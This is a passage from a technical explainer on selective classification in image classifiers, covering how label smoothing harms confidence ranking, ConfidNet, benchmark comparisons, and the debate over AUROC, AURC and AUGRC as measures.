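| Wide ResNet | 93.2 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 91.9 |
| DenseNet | 92.9 | 91.2 | 84.5 | 92.3 |
| ConvMixer | 92.0 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 91.3 |

Label smoothing did the most harm, and focal loss did little harm. The differences were smaller on CIFAR-100, where label smoothing lowered the ResNet-110's AUROC from 85.0% to 82.9%.

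A training method that worsens the ranking can still lower the AURC if it also makes the network more accurate. With mixup, the wide ResNet's E-AURC on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.030 to 0.032, but its AURC fell slightly, from 0.052 to 0.051. The difference between the two measures implies that the error rate fell from about 20% to 19%.

*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) found the same harm from label smoothing across a range of large tasks and network designs. It attributes the harm to label smoothing lowering the top logit more when the answer is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong.

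This follows from the gradient of the cross-entropy, which for each logit is the softmax output minus the target. If the top class is the recorded one, label smoothing lowers its target by the share α, which pushes its logit down. If the top class is wrong, its target rises from 0 to α/(K − 1), which pushes its logit up. For a kind of input where the top class is right with probability c, the average downward push is

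α × (c − (1 − c) / (K − 1))

With ten classes and α = 0.05, the push from label smoothing is 0.049 for inputs that are right 99% of the time and 0.022 for those that are right half the time. This narrows the confidence gap between the two kinds of input, which makes them harder to tell apart.

Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for flat minima instead, meaning weights that can change a little without raising the loss much. They reason that a right answer with a large confidence margin should stay the same when the weights change slightly. They combined two existing ways of finding flat minima and report better rankings than earlier methods, along with good calibration. A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), reports that methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs also often make it harder to find mistakes on familiar inputs.

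### The probability of the true class

Some researchers look for a better score than confidence for finding mistakes, without changing the classifier. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) proposes using the probability that the network gives to the true class, because the confidence values for right answers and mistakes overlap too much.

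For a right answer, this probability is the same as the confidence. For a mistake it is lower, and it can't be above 0.5 because another class has at least as much. Two rules follow for K classes:

- If the true class has a probability above 1/2, the answer is right, because no other class can have more.
- If the true class has a probability below 1/K, the answer is wrong, because the average over all classes is 1/K and some other class must have more.

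Between these limits, the answer can be right or wrong. With ten classes, an answer with a true-class probability of 0.4 is right if no other class has more than 0.3, and wrong if another class has 0.5. In practice, Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between the true-class probabilities of right and wrong answers on CIFAR-10.

The true-class probability separates right answers from wrong ones well partly because calculating it requires the label. New inputs have no label, so a second network, ConfidNet, is trained to predict the probability from the classifier's internal features. ConfidNet has five layers and outputs one number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average squared difference between this number and the true-class probability on the training images. The classifier's own weights stay fixed, so its answers don't change. In the last step, ConfidNet gets its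 own copy of the classifier's earlier layers, and training adjusts those too.

The table compares ConfidNet with softmax confidence on six combinations of dataset and network. CamVid is a set of street scenes in which the network classifies every pixel. The last two columns give the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting mistakes. All values are percentages.

| Data and network | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ConfidNet | Precision-recall, softmax | Precision-recall, ConfidNet |
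|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 97.1 | 97.8 | 37.7 | 57.4 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 98.6 | 98.8 | 35.1 | 45.9 |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 93.2 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 50.7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.5 | 92.1 | 45.4 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 72.0 | 73.7 |
| CamVid, SegNet | 84.4 | 85.0 | 48.5 | 50.5 |

ConfidNet did better in every row, but its AUROC gains were all less than one percentage point. The two large gains in area under the precision-recall curve were both on MNIST, where this measure is least stable because networks make so few mistakes. On CIFAR-10, MC dropout matched ConfidNet's AUROC of 92.1%.

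ConfidNet has to learn about mistakes from training images, on which an accurate classifier makes very few. Training it on a held-out 10% of the data didn't solve this, because that portion contained no more mistakes. For the one-layer MNIST network, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 57% to 33%. The shortage of mistakes may also explain why predicting the true-class probability worked better than predicting only "right" or "wrong" (49.9% against 48.0% on CIFAR-10). The probability is lower for a narrow right answer than for an easy one, so ConfidNet can learn from right answers too.

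### Methods compared on the same tests

Jaeger and colleagues argued that researchers were testing such scores too narrowly, each group with its own data and measures. They compared many methods on six image datasets and on shifted versions of them. Some of their results for convolutional networks are below, as AURC multiplied by 1,000. "Dropout average" is the confidence after averaging 50 MC dropout passes.

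| Test images | Softmax | Dropout average | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, distorted | 93 | 81 | 89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70 | 67 | 73 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet photographs in 13 broad classes | 8.2 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Wild animals from camera traps | 62 | 53 | 143 |
| Tissue samples | 10.1 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Tissue samples, shifted | 143 | 151 | 132 |

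ConfidNet was the best of the three on tissue samples but had more than twice the AURC of plain softmax on the wild animals. The other specialised methods were similarly inconsistent. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures. However, averaging dropout passes improved on softmax confidence for all six ordinary test sets.

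Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs helped mainly when the test included such inputs. One of them ranks inputs by their largest logit, without applying a softmax. For the CIFAR-100 network, it lowered the AURC from 321 to 270 when the test included photographs of unknown objects from Tiny-ImageNet, but raised it from 70 to 88 on ordinary CIFAR-100 images.

Galil and colleagues kept softmax confidence as the score and compared classifiers. On ImageNet, the AUROC ranged from 77% to 88%, with a median of 85%. Some vision transformers did best. One was 99% accurate when it answered only its most confident 47% of images, and 95% accurate when it answered 80%. No other kind of network could answer even 30% of the images with 99% accuracy.

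The design alone doesn't explain this success, because vision transformers trained in other ways were unremarkable. The amount of training data doesn't explain it either, since one successful group had no pretraining. All three successful training recipes used label smoothing, so label smoothing doesn't always prevent a good ranking, though these networks might have ranked even better without it. Among training methods, distillation, in which a network learns to copy another's outputs, most often improved both the AUROC and the ECE. It helped even when the copied network was poor on both.

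Across all 523 classifiers, those with a higher AUROC tended to have a lower ECE (correlation −0.44). But within XCiT, a family of transformers, the correlation was +0.76, so the members whose confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones tended to be worse calibrated. Choosing a classifier by its ECE could therefore mean choosing one whose confidence is less useful for finding its mistakes.

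The two studies have conflicting results for MC dropout. In Galil's comparison, it lowered the AUROC of all 11 networks tested, by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points. However, Galil and colleagues ranked the MC dropout answers by entropy, and the AUROC, unlike the AURC, doesn't reflect the higher accuracy that averaging can bring.

### Which measure to use

Researchers also disagree about how to score a ranking. Galil and colleagues compare two hypothetical programs that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Program A is right 95% of the time, and its confidence is always 0.95. Program B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 on every right answer and 0.4 on every mistake. An investor who follows B only when its confidence is 0.6 never loses. Yet A scores better on ECE, NLL, Brier score and AURC, while B has an AUROC of 1 against A's 0.5.

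They therefore recommend the AUROC or, if the user knows what accuracy is required, the largest coverage that achieves it. The AURC can mislead. For example, EfficientNet-V2-XL had a better AURC than a small vision transformer because it was more accurate overall, but it couldn't reach 95% accuracy at any coverage. The transformer exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%.

Jaeger and colleagues object that the AUROC ignores how many mistakes there are. Some methods change the classifier, and one that adds easily detected mistakes can raise the AUROC while making the classifier worse. The test set of 1,000 can illustrate this. Suppose a change in training turns the 50 right answers at confidence 0.55 into mistakes and leaves everything else the same:

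| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | E-AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 0.77 | 0.056 | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| With 50 more mistakes at 0.55 | 83% | 0.86 | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.034 |
| Always 0.88 | 88% | 0.50 | 0.120 | 0.112 | 0.060 |

The second classifier is never better than the first, but it has a higher AUROC and a lower E-AURC. Only the AURC and the AUGRC (explained below) are better for the first. The two classifiers are equally good for someone who keeps at most 900 answers, because all the added mistakes are among the deferred predictions.

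Galil and colleagues reply to a similar example that real classifiers don't behave this way, because a change that alters the answers would alter the confidences too. Among their 523 classifiers, the correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the one with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. This is good evidence that less accurate classifiers don't generally get higher AUROCs, but the problem can still occur with a particular method. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet had a better AUROC than the dropout average but a slightly worse AURC, because averaging made the classifier more accurate.

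The E-AURC only partly achieves its purpose of removing the influence of accuracy from the AURC. Galil and colleagues compare two classifiers that each give the same confidence to every input, one with 20% accuracy and the other with 80%. Neither classifier's confidence can be used to rank its answers, yet the E-AURC is 0.318 for the first and 0.178 for the second.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) finds that none of the existing measures that combine many thresholds meets its requirements, and singles out the AURC. It proposes the AUGRC, the area under a generalised risk-coverage curve. This curve divides the mistakes kept by the number of all inputs instead of the number of answers kept. The result depends on just the accuracy a and the AUROC:

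AUGRC = a × (1 − a) × (1 − AUROC) + (1 − a)² / 2

The change matters most for the mistakes with the highest confidence. At low coverage, the risk used in the AURC is an average over few answers, so a single mistake near the top of the ranking makes it very high. Among 1,000 predictions, a mistake in first place adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as one in 500th place, but only twice as much to the AUGRC. The heavier weight may suit a user who plans to keep only the few most confident answers, but for everyone else it makes the AURC depend strongly on a handful of mistakes.

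If the user knows the acceptable risk, they can compare classifiers by their coverage at that risk and don't need any of these areas. A comparison without a particular use in mind should report both the accuracy and the AUROC, from which readers can calculate the AUGRC.

### Distance from the class average

Sikar and colleagues (2025) measured the distance from a prediction's softmax outputs to the average outputs for right answers in its class. This distance can also serve as a score. For their vision transformer, keeping only predictions within a distance of 0.05 lowers the error rate on the CIFAR-10 training images from about 0.5% to 0.19%, and keeps roughly 97% of the predictions.

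This score adds little information beyond confidence when a network is very confident. If the class average is close to 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others, the straight-line distance depends mainly on how far the confidence is below 1. With ten classes and a confidence of 0.9, the distance is between 0.105 and 0.141, depending on how the other nine classes share the remaining 0.1. A confident mistake whose output looks like that of a typical right answer also gets a small distance.

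### Deliberate changes to the inputs

All these results are for inputs that nobody has altered to disrupt the ranking. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), Galil and El-Yaniv showed that small deliberate changes to images can make a network more confident in its mistakes than in its right answers, without changing its accuracy. Ensembles and MC dropout were also vulnerable.

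In the worst case, all 120 mistakes in the test set of 1,000 would be at the top of the confidence ranking. The AUROC would be 0, but the accuracy would still be 88%, so someone who monitored only accuracy wouldn't notice the change. The 200 most confident answers would have a risk of 60%, and deferring the 200 least confident would raise the risk from 12% to 15%. A good AUROC or AURC on unaltered images is therefore not evidence that mistakes will still rank low where someone has a reason to tamper with the inputs.
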